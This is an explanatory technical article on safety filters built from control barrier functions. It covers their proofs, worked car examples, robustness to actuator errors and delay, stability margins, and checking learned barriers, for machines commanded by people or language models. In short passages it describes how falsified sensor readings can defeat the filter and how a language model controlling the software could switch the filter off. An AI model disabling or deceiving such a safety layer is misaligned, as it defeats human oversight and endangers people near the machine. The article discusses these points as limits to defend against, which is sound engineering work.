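# Safety guarantees for learned controllers that take commands from language models or people

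## How a safety filter can make any command safe

A safety filter sits between a controller and a machine and changes a command only when necessary to keep the machine safe. The controller can be a person, a neural network or a language model. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run time assurance, and human pilots already fly with it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which went onto F-16 fighters in the autumn of 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

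The designers of that system did not need a theory of what pilots do, and filters appeal to engineers working with learned controllers for the same reason. Hobbs and colleagues point out that neural network controllers are often too complex for anyone to give a rigorous guarantee about the network itself. With a filter, engineers prove something about a much smaller component, and the proof stays valid when someone retrains or replaces the network.

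### Operator, controller, filter, machine

Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, describes a chain of three layers. An operator states a goal, such as reaching a point or holding a speed. A nominal controller turns that goal into moment-by-moment commands, called nominal commands. A safety filter then passes each one to the machine, either unchanged or corrected. Only the filter's designer needs to know where the danger is, and Krstic explicitly allows for an operator who unknowingly asks for an unsafe destination. A language model can stand in for the operator, the controller, or both.

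Two terms describe the machine. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that suffices to predict its motion once the commands are known; for a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. Its dynamics are the equations that say how the state changes. In most of the literature they have the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where the dot means "rate of change", u is the command, f is the motion that happens with no command at all, and g describes how strongly the command acts on each part of the state.

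A machine can be unsafe before it breaks any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule but can no longer avoid a crash. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can look harmless now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Control theorists therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set holds every state that breaks no rule at this moment. The safe set is a smaller set inside it, holding the states from which the machine can still avoid failure, and the filter's job is to keep the machine there.

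The smaller set is useful because it is forward invariant. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if every motion that starts in the set stays in it from then on. If such a set contains no collisions, a machine that starts in it will never collide, and we can prove this without predicting where inside the set the machine will go.

### From Nagumo's condition to a filter

Checking forward invariance directly would mean following every possible motion forever. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a simpler test. It describes the set by a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Because a machine can only leave the set by crossing the edge, it is enough to check that h is not falling where h = 0. For a machine that takes commands, this means that at every point on the edge, some allowed command makes ḣ ≥ 0. The test also requires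 that the slope of h not vanish on the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) recounts how other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970, and how researchers trying to verify computer-controlled systems seem to have found it again in the 2000s.

Nagumo's condition makes a poor filter on its own because it applies only at the edge of the safe set. A filter built on it would do nothing until the machine reached the edge, then intervene with full force. One early fix required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere inside the set, which is far too strict because it forbids the machine from ever moving closer to danger.

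The modern version, which dates from 2014, sits between the two. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state in the safe set, some allowed command satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set h is large, and the machine may approach the edge quickly. Near the edge the permitted rate shrinks, and at the edge it is zero, which is Nagumo's condition again. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive number γ called the gain.

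This inequality is linear in the command when the dynamics have the form above, so the filter needs little computation. At each time step, the filter chooses, from the commands u that satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h), the one closest to the nominal command. Since this means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints, the problem is a quadratic program, which ordinary processors can solve in real time. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) worked the method out in full and applied it to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. With a single barrier and no limits on the command, the solution has an explicit formula. The filter leaves the nominal command unchanged if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise adds the smallest correction needed to satisfy it, in the direction that raises h fastest.

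Auto GCAS belongs to an older family of filters that switch outright from the pilot's command to a fixed recovery manoeuvre. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes switching as the least restrictive scheme in principle, because the filter does nothing until the state reaches the edge of the safe set. But the motion is jerky when the controller keeps pushing the state back towards that edge.

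### Why the source of the command drops out

The proof is short enough to give whole. Suppose the filter's output satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh at every moment. Multiply h by e^(γt) and take the rate of change of the product, which comes to e^(γt)(ḣ + γh). The bracket is never negative, so the product never falls below its starting value. Hence

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

A machine that starts with h above zero has h above zero at every later time.

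The nominal command does not appear in this proof. It enters the quadratic program only in the distance being minimised, not in the constraint. The output satisfies the inequality whatever the nominal command is, and the proof uses only that inequality. The same bound therefore holds whether the command comes from a skilled driver, a drunk one, a random number generator or an attacker who has read the filter's source code. The command can be an untrusted input, meaning that the guarantee does not assume it is correct or well intended. Hobbs and colleagues write that the guarantee holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller".

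*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015), like many other papers, states the textbook theorem for controllers whose output varies with the state without sudden jumps. A language model that issues a new command every two seconds causes such jumps. The exponential bound still holds if the inequality holds between the jumps and the equations of motion still have a solution, which they do when the command switches only finitely many times in any finite period.

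### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall, at distance D and speed v. The driver, human or machine, commands the acceleration u, so Ḋ = −v and v̇ = u. The brakes can slow the car by at most a = 5 m/s², so u cannot go below −5 m/s².

The distance itself, h = D, fails as a barrier because its rate of change, ḣ = −v, does not contain the command u. The pedals change the car's speed, which only later changes the gap, so they cannot alter how fast the gap is closing at a given instant. If the car touches the wall at any speed above zero, h is falling and no command can stop it from falling, so Nagumo's condition does not hold. Control engineers say that this h has relative degree two, because one must differentiate it twice before the command appears. Most position constraints in robotics have the same problem.

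What matters is the room that would remain if the driver braked as hard as possible from now on. A car at speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so take

h = D − v²/(2a).

Ames and colleagues describe the general method behind this choice. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, predicts how it would unfold from the present state, and sets h to the smallest margin along the way. For a car under full braking, this margin is the gap left when the car stops.

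Now the command does appear. The rate of change is ḣ = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a), and the CBF condition ḣ ≥ −γh turns, for a car moving towards the wall, into an upper limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the limit is −a, which is full braking. Everywhere inside the set, the limit is less strict. The filter therefore never requires more braking than the car has, so a command that satisfies the condition always exists.

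With D = 50 m and v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 400/10 = 40 m, which leaves h = 10 m. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the limit is 5 × (0.5 × 10/20 − 1) = −3.75 m/s². The filter replaces any command above −3.75, such as full throttle, coasting or gentle braking at −2, with −3.75. It leaves a command of −4.5 unchanged, because that already brakes harder than required.

Suppose the source of the commands is broken or malicious and always commands full throttle. The filter then holds the condition with equality, and h shrinks as 10·e^(−t/2). The braking grows from 3.75 to roughly 4.3 m/s² over the first three seconds, when the car is 8 m from the wall and moving at under 8 m/s. After five seconds, the car is less than a metre from the wall and moving at about half a metre per second, and it continues to approach without ever reaching the wall.

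The gain determines when the filter brakes and how hard. At the same 50 m and 20 m/s, a gain of 2 would still allow coasting, with harder braking later, whereas a gain of 0.1 would already require braking at 4.75 m/s². All of these gains keep the car from hitting the wall. The strict condition, ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, would require full braking at any distance, even with the wall a kilometre away.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated the same problem in rescaled units, with acceleration limits of ±1 and a start at rest 1.75 units from the wall. The controller always commanded full acceleration towards the wall. They compared two switching filters with two based on quadratic programs, all updating ten times a second. The two switching filters behaved almost identically. Because of the α term, the quadratic-program filters intervened earlier and more gradually, and so used slightly less of the available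 space.

### What the proof does assume

The argument holds for any command, but it depends on many conditions. The car example shows how much each one can matter.

The formula for h assumes that the car can brake at a = 5 m/s², but on a wet road the tyres may manage only 3 m/s². From 50 m and 20 m/s the car then needs almost 67 m to stop. The filter still computes h = 10, a comfortable margin, and although it brakes as hard as the road allows, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. In more complicated machines, the safety condition can conflict with the limits of the actuators, so that no allowed command satisfies it and the usual quadratic programs become infeasible. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) work out, for linear dynamics, the region where this cannot happen. Wang and colleagues show a related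 failure on a small model car that has to stay on a race track. A standard construction for barriers of relative degree two, which ignores limits on acceleration, produced a "safe set" containing many states from which the car could not stay on the track.

The model must also get the rest of the dynamics right, including mass, slope and the delay between command and effect. Small errors may be tolerable, because Xu and colleagues prove that a small enough bounded disturbance pushes the system only a bounded distance outside the safe set. The guarantee does not hold for large errors, as Hobbs and colleagues state.

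The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state, which the machine computes from its sensors. If the estimate is wrong, the filter can permit an unsafe command even though its calculations are correct. For example, if the speedometer reads 15 m/s when the car is doing 20 m/s, the filter computes h = 27.5 m instead of 10 m and permits any acceleration up to about −0.4 m/s². The driver can then barely brake, when the true limit is −3.75 m/s².

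The filter works only if someone has defined the safe set correctly. The car's filter protects against the wall but does not account for a pedestrian in front of it. Even when the safety rule is clear, finding a valid h is the hard part, and Wang and colleagues note that no universal formula exists. The most exact general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the largest possible safe set by solving an equation on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues needed a grid of about 159 million points for a model car with five state variables in an area of six metres by four. About six variables is the practical limit on standard hardware. Beyond that, engineers exploit special structure or train a neural network to approximate h, but the network then needs to be checked too. Where there are no equations for the system,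 some engineers learn the whole filter from simulated experience.

Computation speed matters because the proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but a computer checks it only at intervals. At 20 m/s and ten checks a second, a car travels two metres between checks. Designers usually add a margin to account for this. The language model can be slow as long as the filter underneath it runs on the fast loop. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, put the model's natural timescale at seconds to minutes.

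The machine must also start inside the safe set. If the filter turns on at 30 m and 20 m/s, h is −10 and the formula requires braking at 6.25 m/s². The car cannot brake that hard, so no safe command exists.

The guarantee also rests on an often unstated assumption that nothing can override the filter. Auto GCAS doesn't meet this assumption, because the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and its requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. There were good reasons for this design. In a study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off for good. But the guarantee no longer holds once the filter is off. If a language model controls the machine's software as well as its steering, whether it can turn off the filter depends on computer security, not on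 the barrier function.

### How strong a guarantee, and of what

The bound for the car is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds for every sequence of commands and involves no probabilities. One can extend it to disturbances by requiring safety under every disturbance within a stated limit. Wang and colleagues call such certificates robust, as opposed to stochastic ones, which guarantee only that the machine stays safe with a certain probability.

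A probabilistic guarantee applies to some distribution of situations, such as the roads in a test set or the gusts in a weather record. A 99% guarantee over that distribution is useful against bad luck but may give very little protection against an opponent, who can look for the remaining 1% and produce it every time. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, since a machine that is safe in 99% of independent trips has about a 37% chance of completing a hundred of them safely. Civil aviation, by comparison, uses a threshold of one in a billion.

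Nevertheless, probabilistic statements are often the only ones we can make about a language model. Du and Chan write the model's output as an ideal value plus an error, assume that large errors are improbable, and derive a template for stability. They call it a template rather than a theorem because someone has to supply the error bound for each case. They also find that guarantees weaken steadily as the model moves closer to the fast control loop, from interpreting instructions, through setting parameters and making plans, to issuing motor commands directly. This is consistent with the proof above, because the guarantees that weaken are about the model's own behaviour. A downstream filter limits the physical consequences wherever the model sits, provided that the other assumptions hold.

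A safety filter limits only the consequences that the safe set describes, and it does nothing to get the job done. Computer scientists have separated these two concerns since Leslie Lamport's work in 1977, using "safety" to mean that bad things do not happen and "liveness" to mean that good things eventually do. A filtered robot with an obstacle between it and its goal may halt for ever, because each step its controller proposes is unsafe and the nearest safe command is to stand still. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses this kind of failure for controllers that would always reach their goal without a filter. With a filter, the system can settle at the wrong point, circle endlessly or wander off without limit. The theorem still holds in all these cases, so a report of zero collisions is of little use unless it also states how often the machine finished its task.

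### Where an untrusted signal can get in

Since the proof has a definite shape, one can ask of any suspect signal where in the inequality it would land.

Errors in the physical model are errors in f and g. If a brake responds later or more weakly than modeled, the filter computes the wrong value of ḣ, so the designer has to bound the error in advance or, more pessimistically, assume an adversary chooses it. If h is a neural network, someone must verify that it satisfies the condition over the whole safe set, since a network that satisfies it at a million sample points can still violate it elsewhere.

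The command, u_nom, is the only quantity about which the proof assumes nothing. It can therefore come from a racing driver's pedals, a language model that gives velocity instructions, or a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motions).

The filter can correct an unsafe command, but not a mistake in the rule it enforces. When a language model turns "stay well away from the children" into a region for the filter to enforce, its output becomes h, the function that defines the safe set. If that output is wrong, the filter will enforce the wrong boundary.

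A bad plan reaches the motors only as a series of commands, so the filter still prevents every collision that the safe set covers. But a plan can do harm without a collision, for example by having a robot put a metal bowl in a microwave, and a barrier on distances and speeds does not prevent that. Checking a plan requires rules about the order and meaning of actions.

The state estimate x is perhaps the most awkward entry point, because f, g and h all depend on it. An attacker who controls the sensors can defeat the filter without tampering with the commands, for example by making a car that is 20 metres from the wall appear to be 50 metres away.

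## An automated vehicle whose brakes do not do what they are told

The proof that a filter makes any command safe assumes that the machine carries out the filter's output exactly. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested such a filter on a full-size truck, a heavy tractor unit without its trailer. In simulation, the filter kept the truck at a safe distance behind a vehicle that braked hard. On the real truck, the same filter consistently let it come too close. The truck responded later than the model predicted, and its acceleration differed from the commanded value by up to about 4 m/s².

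The researchers kept a simple model of the truck rather than modeling its engine and brakes in detail. They treated the model's errors as a disturbance and asked how far a disturbance of a given size could push the truck outside its safe set.

### How far a bounded error can push

With a disturbance d added to the command, the dynamics become

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)(u + d).

The only assumption about d is that its size never exceeds some number δ. Alan and colleagues list actuator lag, delay, rounding of commands, saturation and noise as possible sources.

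Let b be the change in ḣ that one unit of command produces (the literature writes L_g h). The filter still enforces ḣ ≥ −γh according to its model, but the disturbance can lower the true ḣ by up to |b|δ. What really holds is

ḣ ≥ −γh − |b|δ.

Suppose the brakes of the car from the previous section, with h = D − v²/(2a), a = 5 m/s² and a gain of 0.5 per second, always deliver 1 m/s² less than commanded. Here b = −v/a, so at speeds up to 20 m/s the shortfall lowers ḣ by at most 4 m/s, and ḣ ≥ −0.5h − 4. The right-hand side is zero at h = −8 m, so h cannot fall below that value. The guarantee therefore weakens from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ −8 m, provided that the brakes can supply whatever the filter commands, apart from the 1 m/s² shortfall.

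Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, turned this kind of statement into a definition for safe sets. A system is input-to-state safe if there is an increasing function ρ, with ρ(0) = 0, such that the enlarged set of states with h ≥ −ρ(δ) is forward invariant under every disturbance no larger than δ. A small error then causes at most a small violation, which shrinks to zero as the error does. The definition covers every signal within the bound, including one chosen by an opponent, but it gives no guarantee if the opponent can exceed the bound.

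A floor of −8 m still allows a crash, because negative h means that the car can no longer stop before the wall at its nominal braking. If the car starts at h = 0, 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, h falls to about −3.8 m and the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s, by which time the filter is commanding 6.5 m/s² of braking. The designer can use the floor to decide how large a buffer to add. If the filter protects a line 8 m in front of the wall, the same calculation shows that the car never hits the wall at any speed above zero.

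An ordinary filter does not always degrade this gently. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u, where the safe set is x ≤ 2 and the command u = 0 keeps the system safe. If the system starts at x = 2 and a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command, x grows without limit, because the disturbance's effect grows with x². A constant disturbance below 0.5 does no harm from the same starting point. This is why the older theorem of Xu and colleagues applies only to disturbances that are "sufficiently small".

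### The added term

Kolathaya and Ames's remedy is to demand more of the command wherever the disturbance has more leverage. In the notation that later papers use, the filter enforces

ḣ ≥ −γh + b²/ε,

where ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. A disturbance can still subtract |b|δ, so the true rate satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh + b²/ε − |b|δ. The last two terms together are smallest when |b| = εδ/2, where they come to −εδ²/4. Whatever the value of b, then,

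ḣ ≥ −γh − εδ²/4, and so h ≥ −εδ²/(4γ)

for any machine that starts above that floor. The leverage b has dropped out. In the runaway example, the extra term with ε = 1 keeps x below 2.25 under the disturbance that previously sent it to infinity.

A smaller ε raises the floor but makes the filter more conservative. For the car, ε = 2 raises the floor from −8 m to −1 m, but the filter then intervenes earlier and, at 20 m/s, requires |b|/ε = 2 m/s² more braking whenever it does. If ε is constant, the filter requires this extra braking at every distance, even when there is no risk of a collision.

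*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) therefore lets ε depend on h. A common choice is ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh), with λ ≥ 0, which is small near the edge of the safe set and large deep inside it. The proof holds as long as ε never decreases as h increases. The floor is the value h* that solves h* = −ε(h*)δ²/(4γ). Since ε shrinks further once h is negative, the filter corrects more strongly as the violation deepens. Researchers now also use input-to-state safe barriers for systems other than vehicles, such as the humanoid robots in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

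An alternative is to fix δ in advance and subtract the worst case, |b|δ. This keeps the original safe set invariant if the bound is right. For the car, it means commanding 1 m/s² more braking than the plain filter would. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), a fixed margin protects the original set only up to the assumed bound and does not degrade gracefully past it. Input-to-state safety also covers larger disturbances, but in general it protects only an enlarged set. Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, include such a fixed margin in the controller of a polishing robot that must keep its contact force within changing limits. They combine it with a method that narrows the range of the model's unknown parameters as data come in, so the filter can become less cautious. They tested it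 in simulation and on a real robot.

### A pendulum and a truck

Alan and colleagues introduce the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a one-metre rod with a motor at the base. The safe set is an ellipse of angles and angular speeds around upright, with h = 1 at the centre. A disturbance torque of 0.75 N·m acts for five seconds in one direction and later for five seconds in the other. The pendulum left the safe set by a wide margin under the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the added term. They tried a constant ε of 0.15 and a tunable one with ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 12. Both guarantee h ≥ −0.1, but the tunable version let the pendulum come closer to the edge before intervening.

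The experiments used a real truck, steered by a person, and a recorded lead vehicle. In every run, the controller received the same recording of the lead vehicle braking hard from 16 m/s, and the researchers used that recording to evaluate the barrier h. The barrier was the gap to the lead vehicle minus a minimum safe gap that depends on both vehicles' speeds, and its gain was 0.1 per second.

After the ordinary filter failed, the researchers compared commanded with actual acceleration, found a largest difference of around 4 m/s², and set δ = 4.5 m/s². They reproduced the failure in simulation by adding the recorded disturbance, and the new term prevented it there. They then drove the truck with nine settings of ε₀ and λ, three runs each. The table below shows six of the nine. Its last column gives the extra distance the truck kept in steady driving, beyond the intended 25 m.

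| ε₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Guaranteed floor of h (m) | Lowest h measured (m) | Extra following distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 | 22.09 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 | 1.02 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 | −0.45 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 | 0.78 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.35 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.27 | 2.2 |

Five of the nine settings kept h above zero throughout, and all nine stayed above their guaranteed floors. The tunable form is clearly useful. The trucks in the second and fourth rows drove almost identically, but one had a guaranteed floor of −202.5 m, which is useless as a guarantee, and the other had a floor of −7 m.

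The theory is less helpful for choosing among the good settings. The setting with the best guaranteed floor, −3.8 m, also had the deepest measured violation. These results are consistent because the floor covers the worst disturbance of up to 4.5 m/s², while the runs tested only one braking event. Since even the best floor is below zero, no setting in the experiment came with a proof of h ≥ 0. The five successes are measurements from that one event and provide little evidence about a different one.

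Alan and colleagues also set δ by measurement, rounding up the largest error they saw to 4.5 m/s². A wet road, worn brakes or a loaded trailer could push the error above that. The theorem would still hold with a larger δ, but if ε is constant, the floor drops with the square of δ, so doubling δ quadruples the permitted violation.

### When the brakes have nothing left

All of these floors assume that the filter can issue any command, however large, because the definition of an input-to-state safe barrier sets no limit. No vehicle satisfies this assumption.

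The car is again at the edge of its safe set, with D = 40 m, v = 20 m/s and h = 0. The brakes now accept commands of at most 5 m/s² and deliver 1 m/s² less than commanded. The filter commands full braking at once, and the car slows at 4 m/s². It needs 50 m to stop but has only 40 m, so it hits the wall at √(400 − 2·4·40), or about 8.9 m/s.

At impact, h is −8 m, which only by coincidence equals the floor calculated for unlimited brakes. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 2 raises that floor to −2 m, but the car with limited brakes still hits the wall at 8.9 m/s because it was already braking as hard as it could. The 8 m buffer also fails to prevent a collision. A car at the edge of the buffered safe set is 48 m from the wall but needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 4 m/s.

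The reason is the term −γh. When h is negative, this term is positive and requires the filter to push the state back towards safety, which for the car means braking harder than the nominal 5 m/s². Graceful degradation depends entirely on this reserve of braking. Without it, h keeps falling by 0.2 m for every metre travelled until the car stops or hits something, and the total loss depends on how far the car travels rather than on γ or ε.

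The bound still fails if we treat the shortfall as a disturbance, as the list of sources above suggests. Just before impact, the filter commands about 7.2 m/s² of braking and the car gets 4, so d is 3.2, not 1. The disturbance grows as the filter commands harder braking, so no δ fixed in advance covers it. The theory can account for saturation only if every command the filter will need, including the added term, stays within a known range.

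Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, work out exactly when they do. At each state, take the best value of ḣ + γh that the actuators can achieve with no disturbance, and call it the reserve. The filter's condition is achievable within the limits if and only if

ε ≥ b²/reserve.

If the reserve is negative, no choice of ε helps. In the paper's example, with a disturbance of 3 and a command limit of 15, some tunings that satisfy the theory need commands beyond the limit. The paper also gives a procedure for choosing ε₀ and λ offline so that the condition holds over the whole safe set.

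This test shows that the car's barrier, which is built on the car's full stopping power, leaves no braking to counter a disturbance. Full braking makes ḣ exactly zero in the model, so the reserve is γh. At 20 m/s and a gain of 0.5, ε must be at least 32/h, which is 3.2 when h is 10 m, 32 when h is 1 m, and infinite at the edge. The tunable theorem requires ε to be smallest near the edge, where the brakes require it to be largest, so no tuning satisfies both.

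In this simple case, the fix is to build h from the braking that the car can reliably deliver. With a = 4 in the formula, the safe distance at 20 m/s increases by 10 m to 50 m. The filter commands 1 m/s² more braking than it needs, to cover the shortfall, and never has to command more than 5 m/s². The guarantee holds only while the shortfall is at most 1 m/s².

For more complicated machines, *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify that a function is a control barrier function when input limits are tight. A backup control barrier function avoids this difficulty by simulating ahead under an emergency controller that engineers have already certified, much as the car's h assumes full braking. But the simulation relies on the model, so wrong parameters produce a wrong prediction. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive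 Backup Control Barrier Functions*, predict with the estimated model and tighten the safety condition according to the prediction's sensitivity to parameter errors. They prove safety when actuator strength is uncertain and inputs are limited, a combination for which the plain theorem fails. The proof covers unknown parameters within known bounds, such as brakes that are some fixed percentage too weak.

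### Lag, delay and sampling

Much of the truck's disturbance was delay. A designer can treat delay as a bounded disturbance if the commands change at a limited rate. If the machine carries out each command τ seconds late, the disturbance d is the difference between the old command and the current one. When the command changes by at most R per second, that difference is at most Rτ. A first-order lag, in which the acceleration approaches its commanded value over a characteristic time, gives the same kind of bound. With a lag of 0.25 s and commands that change by up to 10 m/s² per second, the bound δ is 2.5 m/s².

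Without a limit on R, the only such bound is the full range of the command, so the source of the command, which dropped out of the basic proof, matters again. A δ measured while a smooth cruise controller drives the truck is a poor guide to the δ needed when a language model or a person switches from full throttle to nothing and back. The designer can restore the bound by limiting how fast the filter's output may change, but this adds another actuator limit that h has to allow for.

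If the delay is known, predicting its effect works better than absorbing it. The commands already on their way to the machine determine its motion for the next τ seconds, so the filter can calculate where the machine will be when a new command takes effect and apply the ordinary condition to that predicted state. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves that this preserves the original guarantee when the prediction is exact. A coasting car 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s has h = 10 m, but with a half-second delay it will be 40 m away when a new command takes effect, where h = 0. The filter must therefore command full braking now. The guarantee also requires the machine to stay safe during the first τ seconds, before any new command takes effect.

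*Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (Molnar, Alan and colleagues, 2022) uses prediction to handle the known delay and the tunable input-to-state safety term to handle everything else. In simulations of an automated truck with a 0.5 s delay and an extra 0.25 s lag that the controller did not account for, this combination performed better than ignoring the delay or treating it as part of the disturbance. Exact prediction would require knowing how the vehicle ahead will accelerate over the next half second. Without that knowledge, the prediction error becomes part of d and needs its own bound.

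Sampling is easier to account for. If the command is held for T seconds between checks, ḣ + γh drifts by at most T times its maximum rate of change. For the car at up to 20 m/s with the throttle disabled, that rate is at most 10 m/s², so at ten checks a second the drift is at most 1 m/s, and a buffer of 2 m in h covers it. Some designs replace the continuous-time condition with a requirement that h at the next step be at least a fixed fraction of its current value. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) includes a short proof that this requirement keeps h non-negative at every step. The guarantee does not cover the time between steps.

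Some errors change the gap directly instead of entering through the command. If a wall moves towards the car, for example, braking can only make up for it later. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) extends input-to-state safety to these errors, called unmatched disturbances. Other errors, such as those from a flexible structure that starts to resonate, can grow with the machine's own motion. The engineer then has to include them in the model or show separately that they stay bounded.

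### Safe but barely stable

So far, the question has been whether the state stays in or near the safe set. Engineers who certify aircraft also ask whether the control loop is stable, meaning that it settles after a disturbance instead of oscillating ever more widely. They use margins to measure how far the loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of its corrections can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. When a filter intervenes, it becomes part of the loop, so the margins the engineers designed for no longer apply.

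*Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) studies linear systems with one linear safety constraint. One of its numerical examples is a mid-size aircraft with a limit on its roll rate. The control loop has a phase margin of about 73 degrees while the filter is inactive and 2.88 degrees while it is active. Applying the filter's correction 1.8% too strongly brings the loop to the limit of stability.

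Mousavi and colleagues prove that the safe set stays invariant if the machine applies the correction at full strength or more, but that any weaker correction violates the barrier condition wherever the filter is active. For the aircraft with its original controller, only corrections between 100% and 101.8% of the calculated value satisfy both requirements, and no actuator is that accurate. Redesigning the underlying controller with the filter in mind raised the upper limit to more than sixteen times the calculated value, so the narrow range comes from combining the original controller with the filter, not from filters in general.

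Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*, find a more extreme case in a simple two-variable system. The nominal controller has a gain margin of 8.14 dB, a factor of about 2.6, and a phase margin of 47.2 degrees. Both fall to zero when the filter is active, because it holds the system's speed at its limit and meanwhile nothing regulates the position. Yet in simulation every filtered trajectory stayed within its limits and reached the target. The lost margins are harmless if the system soon leaves the limit, but more worrying for a machine that operates there for long periods, because a small modelling error can then determine whether it settles.

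Autenrieb and colleagues propose a filter that corrects the reference, the target that the autopilot follows, instead of the command to the actuators. The filter uses a model of the aircraft and autopilot together. The autopilot keeps its own feedback law, which they argue makes it easier to add protection to a flight control system that is already certified. In simulations of a missile's pitch control, the method kept the angle of attack within limits. It does not automatically preserve stability margins, because the corrected reference also depends on the state and so creates another feedback path. However, they prove that the loop keeps a required rate of decay, at least for small motions around an operating point, if the filter's output does not react too strongly to changes in the state.

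Both analyses assume a known, linear controller underneath the filter. When a person or a language model closes the loop, engineers have no such controller model from which to calculate a margin. They can still place a conventional autopilot between the untrusted source and the actuators, and filter the reference that the source supplies. The autopilot, whose margins are known, then controls the fast loop.

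## A neural-network barrier checked by computer

The car's barrier fits on one line because an engineer can calculate a stopping distance. Nobody can write such a formula for the states from which a walking robot, or a drone among obstacles, can still be kept safe. In an older method, sum-of-squares programming, a computer searches for a polynomial h and proves that an expression is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. The system's dynamics generally have to be polynomial too, and someone has to choose which terms h may contain. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system with only two state variables that reportedly has no barrier of this kind below degree six.

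Many researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as h. The network takes a state and returns one number. They draw random states and penalise the network when its value is too low at a safe state, when it is too high at an unsafe one, or when even the best allowed command leaves ḣ below −γh.

### Why a small training loss proves nothing

The training loss is an average over the sampled states, so a violation between samples does not increase it. A million samples on an even grid give 1,000 points per axis for a system with two state variables, 32 with four, and about three with twelve, the usual number of state variables for a drone. Ordinary operation might rarely reach a small gap in the barrier, but an opponent who controls the commands can steer the system toward it.

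*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) gives an idea of how well a barrier works when its condition holds nearly everywhere. On a simulated quadrotor, a learned barrier met its condition at 99.1% of the states checked at hover. With only the barrier and the quadratic program, 5 of 576 flights hit an obstacle, by at most 6.6 cm. Adding a check at each time step and an emergency brake prevented all the collisions, but neither addition came with a proof.

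### Bounding a whole cell at once

To prove that h is a control barrier function, a verifier has to show that h is negative at every unsafe state and that, wherever h is not negative, some allowed command gives ḣ + γh ≥ 0. There are infinitely many states, so Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute bounds that hold throughout each one.

For example, the car's barrier is h = D − v²/(2a), with a = 5 m/s² and a gain γ of 0.5 per second. One cell contains all states between 49 and 51 m from the wall and between 19 and 21 m/s. The lowest h in the cell is 49 − 21²/10 = 4.9 m, so γh is at least 2.45. Under full braking, ḣ = −v + v, where the first term comes from the closing gap and the second from the shrinking stopping distance. The first term is at least −21 and the second at least 19, so bounding them separately gives ḣ ≥ −2. The sum ḣ + γh is then at least 0.45,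 which certifies every state in the cell.

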